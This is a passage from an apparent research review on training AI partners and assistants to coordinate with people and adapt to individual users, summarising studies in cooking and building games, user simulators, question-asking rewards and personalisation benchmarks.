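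The network that imitated people also behaved more randomly than a trained agent. Practising with it may have helped only because it exposed the agent to more situations, in which case any sufficiently varied partner would have worked as well. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since the agent trained with a population had the same problems as the one trained with copies of itself. But they acknowledged that training in many different kitchens might recover most of the lost performance without a human model.

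Later researchers had some success with this approach. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a pool of other agents that learned separately and so developed different habits. The pool includes copies saved early in their training, which stand in for less skilled players. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined a pool like this with many computer-generated kitchens and used no human recordings for training.

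They tested six agents with 73 people, each of whom played one game with every agent in random order. The new agent had the highest average score in both kitchens, although it had never trained in either and four of its rivals had trained in those kitchens. Participants also rated it the most adaptable.

This weakens the case that good partners need a realistic model of people, but doesn't refute it, because none of the six agents had trained with a human model. Developers can also combine realism and variety. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a model that generates practice partners and can learn from simulated players or from records of real players.

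Zhang and colleagues' agent also adapted to its current partner. During training, it had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which depends partly on what the partner does. The researchers could estimate the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and the estimate improved as the game went on. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, because it could rely on the partner to fill that pot. With a beginner, it walked to another pot and made sure at least one soup got started. When people played, the estimate of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported.

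This is evidence that an agent can learn something useful about one person within a short game. It is weaker evidence that this learning helped the people who played, because the researchers did not test a version without the prediction task with people. Removing the task did hurt performance in games between artificial agents.

Variety in skill also doesn't guarantee variety in preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds tomatoes to the game and considers a player who dislikes onions. In one of its kitchens, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so a pool of agents trained to maximise the score never makes any. Although these agents have many different habits, they all aim for the highest score, so an agent that practised with them spoils the player's tomato soup.

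*Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to carry furniture-like objects with a partner, using recordings of people and extra examples of how partners might behave. The agent also predicted its partner's next action and simulated the result before choosing its own. With 32 participants, the task completion rate was 65%, compared with 39% for an agent that only imitated the recordings. The two agents differed in several ways, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from a better model of the human.

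### Helping someone build a house

In Overcooked, both cooks know what they are making, but an assistant usually has to find out what the user wants. *AssistanceZero* tests this harder problem in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person sees a blueprint of a house and starts building it. The assistant can place and remove blocks but can't see the blueprint, which could show any of more than 10^400 possible houses. Both gain one point for each correct action and lose one for each incorrect action.

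This is an assistance game, in which only the human knows the shared goal. To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of how someone who knows the blueprint would build, and they compared eight. Two were agents that tried to earn the most points, and one of them approximated noisily rational choice. Three imitated recordings of five people, who had built 18 houses in total. The other three added planning to those imitations.

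The table shows the best predictor from each of the last two groups. Prediction error measures how little probability a model gave to what people did when building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.2 | 99% |
| Maximises points by planning | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans | 2.0 | 75% |
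| Real people | | 80% |

The first two models predicted people's actions badly and built much too fast. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Adding planning made its predictions slightly worse but brought its overall pace much closer to real people's.

The researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models as simulated partners. Overall, the models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants. As in Milli and Dragan's experiment, the model that predicted people best was not the most useful. But the researchers tested only one of the eight assistants with people.

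A standard reinforcement learning method failed to produce a useful assistant even with a fixed human model. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to place blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' method trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's next action. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and choose among them.

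In the study with people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an expert human, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, in random order. Participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone.

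Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it could work out the right height and remove the rest. So it was adapting to the individual, although it inferred their goal using a model of how people in general build. The study doesn't show how much that model contributed, because the imitator also differed in its training method.

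### Four ways to simulate a user

Suh and colleagues ran the cleanest test with a chat assistant, changing only the user simulator. The simulator received a summary of what a real user had wanted from a conversation with a chatbot, then chatted with the assistant for up to five turns. The assistant received only the messages. Two other language models, which were told what the user had wanted, scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to raise that score.

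The experiment used four simulators built from the same 14-billion-parameter language model. The first was instructed to act like a user. The second had the same instruction but began with a real user's opening message. The third was given a random personality, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers. The fourth was trained on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots.

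The assistants were small, with 3 billion parameters each. Suh and colleagues tested all of them on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations that uses language models to check each answer against a list of requirements. They tested only the original and two of the trained assistants with people. The percentages below are how often each trained assistant beat the original.

| Simulator used in training | Wins on WildBench | Requirements met on WildBench | Wins with people |
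|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | | 51.1% | |
| Told to act like a user | 55.4% | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Random personality | 61.3% | 57.7% | Not tested |
| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% | 58.1% |

Each of the 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. They chose a topic they knew something about and answered a few questions about what they wanted to write. They then chatted with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns. At each turn they picked the better answer, and the conversation continued from that answer.

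In tests with people, the assistant trained with the realistic simulator had a win rate of 54.3% to 61.8% (95% confidence interval) against the original assistant, which had no simulator training. It also beat the assistant trained with the simplest simulator in 57.3% of comparisons. Training with the simplest simulator had no detectable benefit for people, as the interval for that assistant's win rate against the original was 46.5% to 54.9%. These differences are modest, since even the best assistant lost about four in ten comparisons with the original.

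Its advantage on WildBench was largest for creative writing, role-playing and editing. For mathematics and coding, it did not do significantly better than the assistant trained with the simplest simulator. It also did not improve significantly on the original in numerical accuracy or code correctness. Suh and colleagues suggest that responding to what the user wants matters more in open-ended work than in these subjects, where success depends mainly on solving the problem. A better model of users could still help programmers who describe only part of what they need, but this experiment found no such benefit.

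A more capable language model did not make up for a lack of data from real users. When Suh and colleagues used newer and larger models for the simulator with a random personality, the resulting assistants did not improve significantly. With a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the simulator trained on real messages, the assistant's win rate over the original on WildBench rose from 68.4% to 75.0%.

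The experiment also shows why developers should not test an assistant only with the simulator used to train it. Training with the simplest simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked it no better than the original. This assistant scored 72.9 with the simulator trained on real messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. The gap between assistants trained with artificial and realistic users also grew as conversations got longer.

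Even tests with the realistic simulator may have overestimated the gains from training. The original assistant scored 60.9 with it and the assistant trained with the simplest simulator scored 12 points higher, but the participants' choices showed no improvement. Some of the difference could come from the tasks, since the simulated conversations covered many subjects and the participants did only writing tasks.

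It is again unclear whether realism or variety makes the difference, because real users' messages are both more lifelike and less predictable than those of a language model playing a user. The simulator with random personalities added some variety without training on real messages, and the assistant trained with it closed part of the gap on WildBench. Suh and colleagues did not test whether more varied simulated users would close the rest.

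Some participants' comments suggest that personalisation could have helped. One chose an assistant because it wrote a slightly longer letter, as they wanted. Another preferred the original because its short answers suited a short blog post. But both participants could also have asked for the length they wanted.

Researchers could test personalisation with a similar design. They could fit a simulator to each participant's past messages, then compare an assistant trained with that simulator to one trained with another participant's simulator. Both simulators would be realistic, so the comparison would test whether matching the simulator to the participant helps.

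The results might also differ for much larger assistants, which already handle vague and changing requests better than a 3-billion-parameter model. Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment on an even smaller assistant but not on a large one.

### Charging for the user's effort

RLHF usually scores one answer at a time, which gives an assistant little reason to ask questions. Asking "Direct or cheap?" doesn't book a flight to Lisbon, so a judge may prefer a reply that names a flight. If training rewards the whole conversation instead, the assistant gets credit for a question that leads to a better booking. But it may then ask too many questions unless training also penalizes it for taking up the user's time.

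CollabLLM (Wu and others, 2025) trains an assistant through conversations with a simulated user. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say that this kind of training has improved collaboration with real people. They say CollabLLM covers mathematics, coding and editing, and rewards task success and engagement with the user, but not adaptation to different users' preferences. Suh and colleagues based their study with people on Wu and others' study.

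Sun and colleagues' own method, PPP, is the training that Zhou and Sun described. It adds up three rewards, for completing the task, for asking good questions and for following the user's preferences. The second reward depends on how much effort each question demands:

- If the user can easily answer every question from what they already have in mind, the agent gains 0.05.
- Each question the user cannot answer costs 0.1.
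- Each question that would make the user do extra work, such as reading through code, costs 0.5.

The parent booking a flight could easily answer "direct or cheap?", but answering a question about the airline's baggage rules would take work that the agent should do itself.

The third reward adds 0.05 for following a preference and subtracts points for violating one. The researchers wrote 20 preferences about how users like to interact, such as wanting no questions or wanting them all at the start. They used 12 in training and kept 8 for testing. The user states these preferences, so the training teaches the agent to follow them more than to infer them.

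To see what each reward did, Sun and colleagues trained versions of the agent without it. The table gives results for finding the parts of a program that need changing when simulated users make vague requests. "Low effort" is the share of sessions that demanded little of the user. A session did not count as low effort if the agent asked a difficult question or guessed wrongly without asking anything.

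| Version | Task score | Low effort | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Rewarded for the task only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

The version rewarded only for the task showed the decline in following preferences that Zhou and Sun reported. Adding the other two rewards prevented this decline, with almost no loss in the task score. The agent also learned to ask at least one question for every vague request, up from half of them, and still asked few questions when the request was precise.

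Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with three agents on 100 software problems, making 300 sessions in total:

| Agent | Overall rating | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.45 | 70% |
| Same model with PPP | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

PPP raised the rating while barely changing the share of problems solved, so better interaction probably accounts for most of the gain. The trained agent also matched GPT-5's rating while solving fewer problems. Participants said the number of questions it asked was about right in 79% of sessions, but some complained about excessive or generic questions. It also asked people more high-effort questions than the other agents did, although it had rarely asked such questions in simulation. Its estimate of what people would find easy to answer did not transfer well to real people.

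The ratings don't show which part of the training helped, because no participant worked with a version rewarded only for the task, without the penalty for effort or the reward for following preferences. Participants could also see the full problem description and the correct solution, which real users would not have.

The simulated users in PPP came from a language model told to play a part. The same approach brought no detectable benefit in Suh and colleagues' study with people. The two results are compatible because Suh and colleagues rewarded a judge's general impression of the conversation, while Sun and colleagues rewarded specific behaviour, such as asking answerable questions. A crude simulator may be good enough to teach an agent to ask questions, even if it can't teach the agent how people write and react.

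### Partners that score well and partners people like

GPT-5 solved more problems than the PPP agent but didn't earn a much better rating. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper difference between performance and preference. In its game, a person and an AI partner tried to get the highest possible team score by catching moving targets worth different numbers of points.

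The researchers wrote five partners by hand, all based on the same planning program. The Ignorant partner ignored what the person was trying to catch. The Omit partner left alone any target the person had clicked or would catch on the way. The other three each added a rule to Omit. Each of the 287 participants played with two of the partners and chose the one they preferred, then repeated this with a different number of targets on the screen.

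| Partner | Rule | Chosen, up to 5 targets | Chosen, up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Ignores the person's plans | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoids the person's targets | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stays in the other half of the screen | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Also pauses before choosing a target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Also takes the least valuable targets first | 67% | 44% |

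With few targets, teams with the Ignorant partner had the highest average score, closely followed by teams with Omit. With many targets, teams with Omit scored slightly higher than teams with the Ignorant partner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ignoring the person did little or no damage to the team's score, because the partner's own catches made up for the ones the person lost. The Ignorant partner was still the least popular in both conditions.

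People preferred partners whose scores were close to their own, and they disliked falling behind more than being ahead. Neither score on its own noticeably affected their choice. When targets were scarce, they also avoided partners that took targets people were already chasing. Many participants explained their choices in terms of teamwork.

The Ignorant partner did not leave people worse off as measured by the team score, which the researchers had asked participants to maximise, but it clearly did as measured by the participants' own choices. A company that judged partners only by team score could choose the Ignorant one without foreseeing that people would stop using it.

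A game about catching targets may exaggerate how much people care about contributing. People may be happy for an assistant to do all the work of booking a flight, but not of writing a personal statement. But the popular partners needed little information about the person. Omit used only the targets the person was currently pursuing, applied the same rule to everyone, and barely lowered the team's score.

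## Tests with simulated users

The partners in the target-catching game could see what the person wanted, but an assistant booking a dinner has to find out how many people are coming. To test whether it has, a researcher needs to know the right answer, and real people don't always reveal what they want or know it themselves. With a simulated user, the researcher decides what the user wants before the test begins.

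In most of these tests, researchers write a hidden profile of a user's preferences and give the assistant a request that leaves some of those preferences out. A user simulator that has the profile answers the assistant's questions. The researchers then score how well the result fits the profile, separately from whether the assistant completed the task.

*iPrefBench* has all four parts. Its simulated user is Jordan Avery, the fictional owner of a phone with 26 mock apps. The agent receives a log of 3,051 events from Jordan's past, operates the phone by tapping and typing, and can send Jordan a question at any point. Jordan makes 130 requests. The designers labelled each detail missing from a request as inferable if the agent can work it out from the log, or ask-only if only Jordan knows it. Where possible, they chose ask-only answers that differ from the app's default settings, so an agent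 can't succeed by leaving the defaults alone.

### One request from start to finish

Jordan asks for a table for dinner tomorrow night at a Japanese restaurant, "somewhere nice". In the hidden profile, Jordan wants a table for three at 7:30. The party size and time are both ask-only. In the log, Jordan always chooses a seat when booking and usually sits at the bar in an izakaya, a Japanese pub, so the seating preference is inferable.

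In one recorded run, the agent searched for Japanese restaurants and chose an izakaya because it seemed nicer than a ramen shop. The app had filled in two guests, and the first free table was at 7:00. The agent noted that everything matched the request and confirmed the booking without considering where Jordan would sit. Two guests was wrong, though it was a plausible guess because Jordan had eaten there in a party of two a week earlier.

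Another language model then grades the run. It compares the agent's actions and screenshots with the hidden answers and passes or fails each criterion on a list. A request counts as a success only if every criterion passes. Here the agent made a reservation but got the party size, the time and the seat wrong.

A better agent would have chosen the bar from the log and sent one message asking for the time and the number of guests. The simulator would have answered only those two questions, because its instructions forbid it to volunteer information.

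The questions get their own scores, recall and precision. Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent asks about. Precision is the share of its requests for information that obtain a new ask-only detail. The better agent would score 100% on both. If it had also asked where Jordan wanted to sit, its precision would have dropped to two thirds. The agent in the recorded run asked about neither the time nor the party size, so its recall was zero.

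### Inferring and asking

*iPrefBench* reports results for seven models from 2026:

| Model | Actions completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Requests entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 36.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 36.2% |
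| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 26.2% |

The last column is strict because an average request has about five criteria and failing one fails the whole request. The gap between the third and fourth columns is more informative. Every model did worse on details it had to ask for, mainly because the models rarely asked. The average request had 0.89 ask-only details, but the models sent between 0.08 and 0.35 messages per request. Claude Opus 5 asked about 44% of the ask-only details and Gemini 3.7 Flash about 11%. When the models did ask, their questions were clear, but between 23% and 40% of what they requested was unnecessary or repeated.

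The researchers read every failed run by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and found that at least 84% of each model's failures included a mistake about the user. Sometimes the agent did not notice that it had to make a decision. When Jordan wanted a round trip for "a few days coming up", one agent accepted the dates that the app had filled in. Sometimes the agent noticed but guessed, and in one case it booked a car for four people when Jordan's group had five. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking, then found reasons to guess instead. Agents also misread the log. One started recording a run as Jordan's "usual morning workout", although Jordan had switched to cycling a month earlier.

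Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTARENA*, gave agents screenshots of what a user had done on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map site. This made preferences harder to infer than from Jordan's log, which is written in plain sentences. They invented ten users with twelve preferences each, and had a language model act out each preference. The agents then faced 480 new tasks that left out the preferences, and they could not ask about them. For example, one user always looked up driving routes, so if this user wanted to know how long a journey takes, the right answer was the driving time.

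The results for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, show how much each kind of information was worth:

| What the agent had | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 7.7% |
| The history of a user with contrary preferences | 7.5% |
| The user's own history | 15.6% |
| The user's full list of preferences | 68.3% |
| Only the preference information that the task needed | 82.9% |

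The second row is a control that most studies of personalisation lack. If histories had helped merely by showing how the websites work, a stranger's history would have helped too. It did not, so the gain came from information about the particular user. The stranger's history also did almost no harm, but a score of 7.7% could not have fallen much.

Agents lost information at every stage. The software first searched the user's twelve past sessions for the two that seemed most relevant, and it found a right one 72% of the time. A small language model then described the preference shown in those sessions, and the agent acted on that description. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour matched the user's preference in only 28% of tasks. Even when it matched, the agent completed just 47% of the tasks, because it clicked on the wrong things, repeated the same actions or failed to stop. One agent identified the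 need to sort the products alphabetically but still could not finish. A test of memory alone would not measure whether an agent can act on a preference.

The histories did contain the information, because two people who looked at 60 of the sessions named the right preference 86% of the time. Some of the loss is specific to the software that Shin and colleagues used. Its search relied on how pages looked, and a page looks much the same whether a shopper saves an item to a wish list or puts it in the cart. The search found the right session for a preference for one or the other only 5% of the time, but when it did, the agents usually behaved correctly. Tasks that depended on two preferences were harder, and Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 22.9% with one preference to 8.3% with two.

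### Preferences that shift or appear during the task

Jordan's preferences are fixed before each request, but the 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks in *AcCoRD* include preferences that change or form along the way. One simulated shopper wants a dairy-free protein powder but says so only when the agent asks. The shopper would also prefer a powder without genetically modified ingredients, but would accept one that contains them, with a satisfaction of 4 out of 10. The shopper wants strawberry flavour, but will settle for vanilla once the agent explains that strawberry is unavailable. The shopper does not realise that a 19-serving pack would be ideal unless the agent mentions one.

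The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, earned these average scores, where 1 means that it fully satisfied every preference of that kind:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated until the agent asks | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unavailable, with a fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed when the agent mentions an option | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent still earns some credit when it fails to meet one. No model satisfied all of a user's preferences in even 30% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's best rates were 29.1% for shopping and 21.0% for travel, while GPT-5.1 reached 26.0% and 6.0%.

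These agents also talked to the user very little. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent no messages in at least half of the shopping tasks it completed under the standard instructions. A user who isn't told what the agent has found can't respond with a new preference.

All the models in *AcCoRD* date from 2025 or earlier, but an incident in *iPrefBench* suggests that newer agents still struggle when something is unavailable. Jordan wanted another ribeye steak like the one in a past order, and the shop had none. The agent ran ten different searches for the ribeye, although Jordan would have accepted a New York strip from another shop.

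### Users who do not yet know what they want

Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can state a size, a budget and a colour, but may never have heard of lugs, the ridges on the sole. The depth of the lugs affects which ground the boots are safe on. The assistant has to explain this before it can get a useful answer about which depth the buyer prefers.

*Beyond expert users* formalises this in a model called CoPref. Each product has a set of features, and at any moment the user has preferences about only some of them. That smaller set grows when the assistant raises a feature in a way that suits it. CoPref borrows three categories from economics:

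| Feature | Example | What lets the user form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | Sequins on a top | An example |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation |

Asking a question therefore works only for search features. A feature's category can vary from person to person, so a tailor may be able to answer a question about viscose when most shoppers cannot. The model also assumes that one suitable message is enough and that users never forget or revise a preference, so its users are easier to help than real ones.

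CoShop, the test built on this model, covers clothes, films and books. Each of its 300 simulated users is based on a real person's record of purchases or ratings, and the hidden target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The user starts with too few preferences to identify the target. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask 20 questions and show 10 items. It then searches a catalogue of at least 26,000 items and recommends five. The user picks one, judging only by the features on which they have formed a preference, so an agent can fail even when it recommends the target, because the user may not recognise it.

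Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 94.3% accurate when it received all of the user's preferences at the start. When it instead had a conversation with a CoPref user, the user ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. The best result for any model in any catalogue was 56%, which GPT-5.2 achieved with clothes. To isolate the effect of the user, the researchers also tested simulated users who could answer questions about any feature. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with those users and 27.7% with CoPref users.

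GPT-5.2 often ended conversations too soon, 37% of them after two turns, and concentrated on searching. In a fifth of its questions, it asked users to confirm something they had already said. GPT-4.1 mini is a much weaker model, but it used all five turns, helped its users develop more of their preferences and had the highest average score, 36%. None of the models volunteered technical explanations, so their users never formed preferences about credence features.

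A study with 25 people supports the basic idea. Participants imagined shopping for a sweater and considered ten features, such as neckline and material. For each, they could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could answer all ten directly. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. But the researchers counted any answer as a preference. Everyone who asked for help also received it, so some participants might have answered on a second request anyway. The study also doesn't show whether they would have been happier with the sweater.

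CoShop's own categories are less convincing. They are based on how often each person bought items with a feature, compared with how common the feature is in the catalogue. This means that every clothes shopper needs to see examples before forming a preference about waterproofing, and every reader needs an explanation before forming one about a book's author. Most people could answer a question about either immediately. The program that detected which features an agent had asked about was also right only 74% of the time, compared with 94% for detecting which items the agent had shown. CoShop therefore probably exaggerates how often questions fail. Requiring an agent to find one exact item among thousands is also harsh, since a real shopper may be just as happy with a similar sweater.

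### How the agent works with the user

An agent can get every detail of a task right and still annoy the user by asking for confirmation at each step. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn how someone likes to work. They defined 31 preferences about pace, confirmation, error handling and the like, and gave each simulated user one. The users never stated their preference but acted on it. For example, a user who liked a fast pace might give the whole task in a single message.

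Four models from 2025 each attempted 283 tasks twice, the first time with only general instructions. The second time, they also had a record of an earlier conversation in which the user had reacted to an agent's behaviour, and were told to infer the user's preferences from it. Language models rated the results from 1 to 5. The average score for fitting the user's preference rose by 18.5%, from 3.28 to 3.88, and the score for the user's experience rose by 7.6%. Gemini 3 Flash improved the most on fit, from 3.14 to 4.15, while Kimi K2 barely improved. The agents also used their tools slightly more accurately, so adapting to the user did not generally make them worse at the task.

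The earlier conversation may have helped both by revealing this user's preference and by showing the agent what users in general dislike. Unlike Shin and colleagues, Li and colleagues did not test the agents with a different user's conversation, so we can't count the whole gain as evidence for personalisation.

### Long histories

A user may mention a preference once and expect an assistant to follow it months later. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built conversation histories for 100 invented users with 1,300 preferences between them. They expressed each original preference in four ways: the user stated it directly, mentioned it while discussing something else, implied it through tone, or revealed it gradually by describing experiences in several conversations. They then added unrelated conversations until the longest histories had about 247,000 tokens,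 the word fragments that language models process.

The models followed preferences less well as the histories grew longer and as users stated their preferences less directly. They also had trouble applying a preference to a new subject. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may want similar cleaning products.

Models scored far above the 25% expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options. But when Guo and colleagues showed one option at a time and asked whether it suited the user, scores were much closer to the 50% expected from guessing. They suspect that models can often pick the right option without information about the user's preference. For example, if a user dislikes seafood, the three wrong answers may all be seafood restaurants, so the right one stands out. Multiple-choice tests of memory are therefore likely to overstate how accurately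 an assistant can identify what suits its user.

### How much the remedies recover

Researchers tried several remedies on the tests described above, without retraining the models:

| Remedy | Model and tasks | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions before starting | Claude Sonnet 5, phone | Requests entirely right | 39.2% | 53.8% |
| Ask questions before starting | Qwen3.8-27B, phone | Requests entirely right | 26.2% | 35.4% |
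| Consider uncertainty at every step | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | All preferences met | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Consider uncertainty at every step | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | All preferences met | 21.0% | 19.0% |
| Retrieve 50 relevant past events | Qwen3.8-27B, phone | Inferable details right | 35% | 63% |
| Provide past purchases or ratings | GPT-4.1 mini, CoShop | Right item chosen | 36% | 24% |
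| Describe example items in full | GPT-4.1 mini, CoShop | Right item chosen | 36% | 46% |

A separate stage for questions helped most with ask-only details. In *iPrefBench*, the agent had to read the request and the log, list whatever it could not settle, and ask about it before using the phone. Claude Sonnet 5 then got 82.0% of the ask-only details right, up from 41.5%, but it also asked more unnecessary questions, and its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. It sent 1.13 more messages per request, or about eight for each additional request that it got entirely right. In the earlier flight example, each question subtracted 2 from the value of the outcome, and the right booking was worth 20 more than the wrong one. With those values, eight questions would subtract 16, leaving a small net gain of about 4 for each additional request.

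A general reminder to think about uncertainty helped far less. In *AcCoRD*, the agent had to state before each step whether it was unsure about the user's preferences and, if it was, send a message instead of acting. The changes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are small enough to be due to chance. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 95.7% to 22.5%. The two remedies differ in timing and wording and were tested on different models and tasks, so the comparison does not show why one worked better.

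Retrieving a user's history helps an assistant with details that can be inferred from it. With fifty relevant events, Qwen3.8-27B reached 63% on these inferable details, and the full log did not improve the result. But more history also made the model less likely to ask about details that the history did not cover. The share of these ask-only details that it asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as the history grew to the full log. The overconfident flight assistant in the theoretical example made a similar mistake when it booked a flight based on one past choice.

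Results also depend on how the software gives the assistant the user's history. With Gemini 3 Pro, Shin and colleagues' retrieval system closed only about a tenth of the gap between knowing nothing and knowing exactly what the task required, while a complete list of the user's preferences closed four fifths. In CoShop, access to past purchases or ratings lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score in all three catalogues, because past behaviour could not reveal preferences that users had not yet formed. Describing every feature of the example items worked better because it taught users what to look for. However, these descriptions were crude lists of every feature in the catalogue, and a real shopper might not read them to the end.

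### Whether the simulated users are good enough

Researchers check that their simulated users behave as instructed. Reviewers inspected 89 answers in *iPrefBench* and found that 86 agreed with the profile and contained only what the agent had asked for. The simulator in *AcCoRD* was less reliable. When an agent mentioned an option that should have triggered a new preference, the simulator revealed that preference in only 78% of shopping cases and 75% of travel cases. These failures account for some of the lost points, but not enough to explain a score as low as 0.23.

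A simulated user that follows its script perfectly can still be easier to serve than a real person. Jordan answers every question immediately, correctly and without irritation, which favours agents that ask. The designers also edited Jordan's log wherever it contained weak or mixed evidence of a preference, until it pointed clearly one way. Agents would probably infer less from a real person's phone. In other respects, Jordan is harder to serve. A real person who wants dinner for three may say so unprompted, or notice the wrong number on the confirmation and object. Zhou and colleagues found that agents generally did better with simulated customers than with real ones, but their simulators volunteered a lot of information, which Jordan is forbidden to do.

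Model judges can be reliable on matters of fact, such as whether a booking was for three people. In *iPrefBench*, which uses criteria of this kind, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 95.7% of criteria, and a judge from a different company gave similar results. Judging whether someone enjoyed working with an agent is harder. Li and colleagues used the four models they were testing as judges, and individual judges often disagreed, although their average was more stable. Five volunteers rated 20 of the conversations, which they had not taken part in, and the correlation between their ratings and the judges' ranged from 0.52 to 0.78 across aspects of the interaction.

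Users may disagree with a model's judgement of a response. In a 2026 study of personalised research reports, four model judges predicted real users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the majority answer would have. A model's rating of user satisfaction therefore deserves much less weight than its check of a booking against a list.

The choice of tasks limits all of these results, however good the simulator and the judge. Shin and colleagues reviewed every task to make sure nobody could solve it without knowing the user's preference. This makes the test sensitive, but it also guarantees that an assistant that ignores the user will do badly. The difference between 7.7% and 82.9% measures how much ignoring users lowers performance when their preferences decide the answer, but not how often that happens in everyday requests.

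## Trials of memory and adaptation with real people

Researchers can check an assistant's guesses about a simulated user against that user's written profile. Real people come without one, so the assistant has to build a profile, and researchers have to judge it by whether the person ends up better off.

### Building a model of one person

An assistant that learns about its user has to record information about the person, draw an inference from it, store the inference, retrieve it at the right moment, apply it, and revise it when it goes out of date. A mistake at one step affects the later ones. If a parent says that long stopovers are impossible with a toddler and the assistant infers only "prefers direct flights", it will book direct flights even when the parent travels alone, however well it stores and retrieves the note.

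*Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes a design with separate stores for different kinds of information. The latest messages stay word for word in a short-term memory. A language model condenses older exchanges into summaries of the main topics. After every exchange, a language model also writes a short note for the long-term memory, with a date, subject tags and links to the five most closely related notes. A profile holds more stable facts, such as the person's name, interests and preferred tone.

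When the user asks something, one program checks whether the request needs any of this information. If it does, a second program searches the stores, and a third checks the results and starts another search if they are not good enough. A fourth writes the answer in a style that fits the profile. Each new note also triggers an update of the five notes linked to it, to keep the memory current. If the parent later says that the child now sleeps through long journeys, the system should revise its note about stopovers, provided that it links the two.

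Another design stores advice on how to work with the user. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), the assistant reviews each session when it ends and records the user's preferences, when they apply and what satisfied them. It reads the whole memory at the start of the next session and picks out the relevant parts at every turn. Mem0, an existing system, tended to store facts about the subject of a conversation, such as the importance of communicating with parents, while the new system stored, for example, that the user likes a narrative style and several possible approaches. Recording when a preference applies partly answers Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection that a stored preference is misleading without the reason for it.

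### Asking, reading and watching

Assistants can capture information about a person in three main ways:

| Source | What the assistant uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Ratings, instructions and answers to questions | People cannot always put what they want into words |
| Conversations | What the person said and how they reacted | The person brings only some of their life to the assistant |
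| Watched computer use | Screenshots of work in many programs | The assistant has to guess why the person did what they did |

In 2025, Shaikh and others introduced the General User Model, which turns a record of someone's computer use into statements about their behaviour and preferences, and refines them as new observations arrive. *Behavior Latticing* criticises this and similar methods for grouping behaviour that looks alike, because actions that look unrelated can have the same motive.

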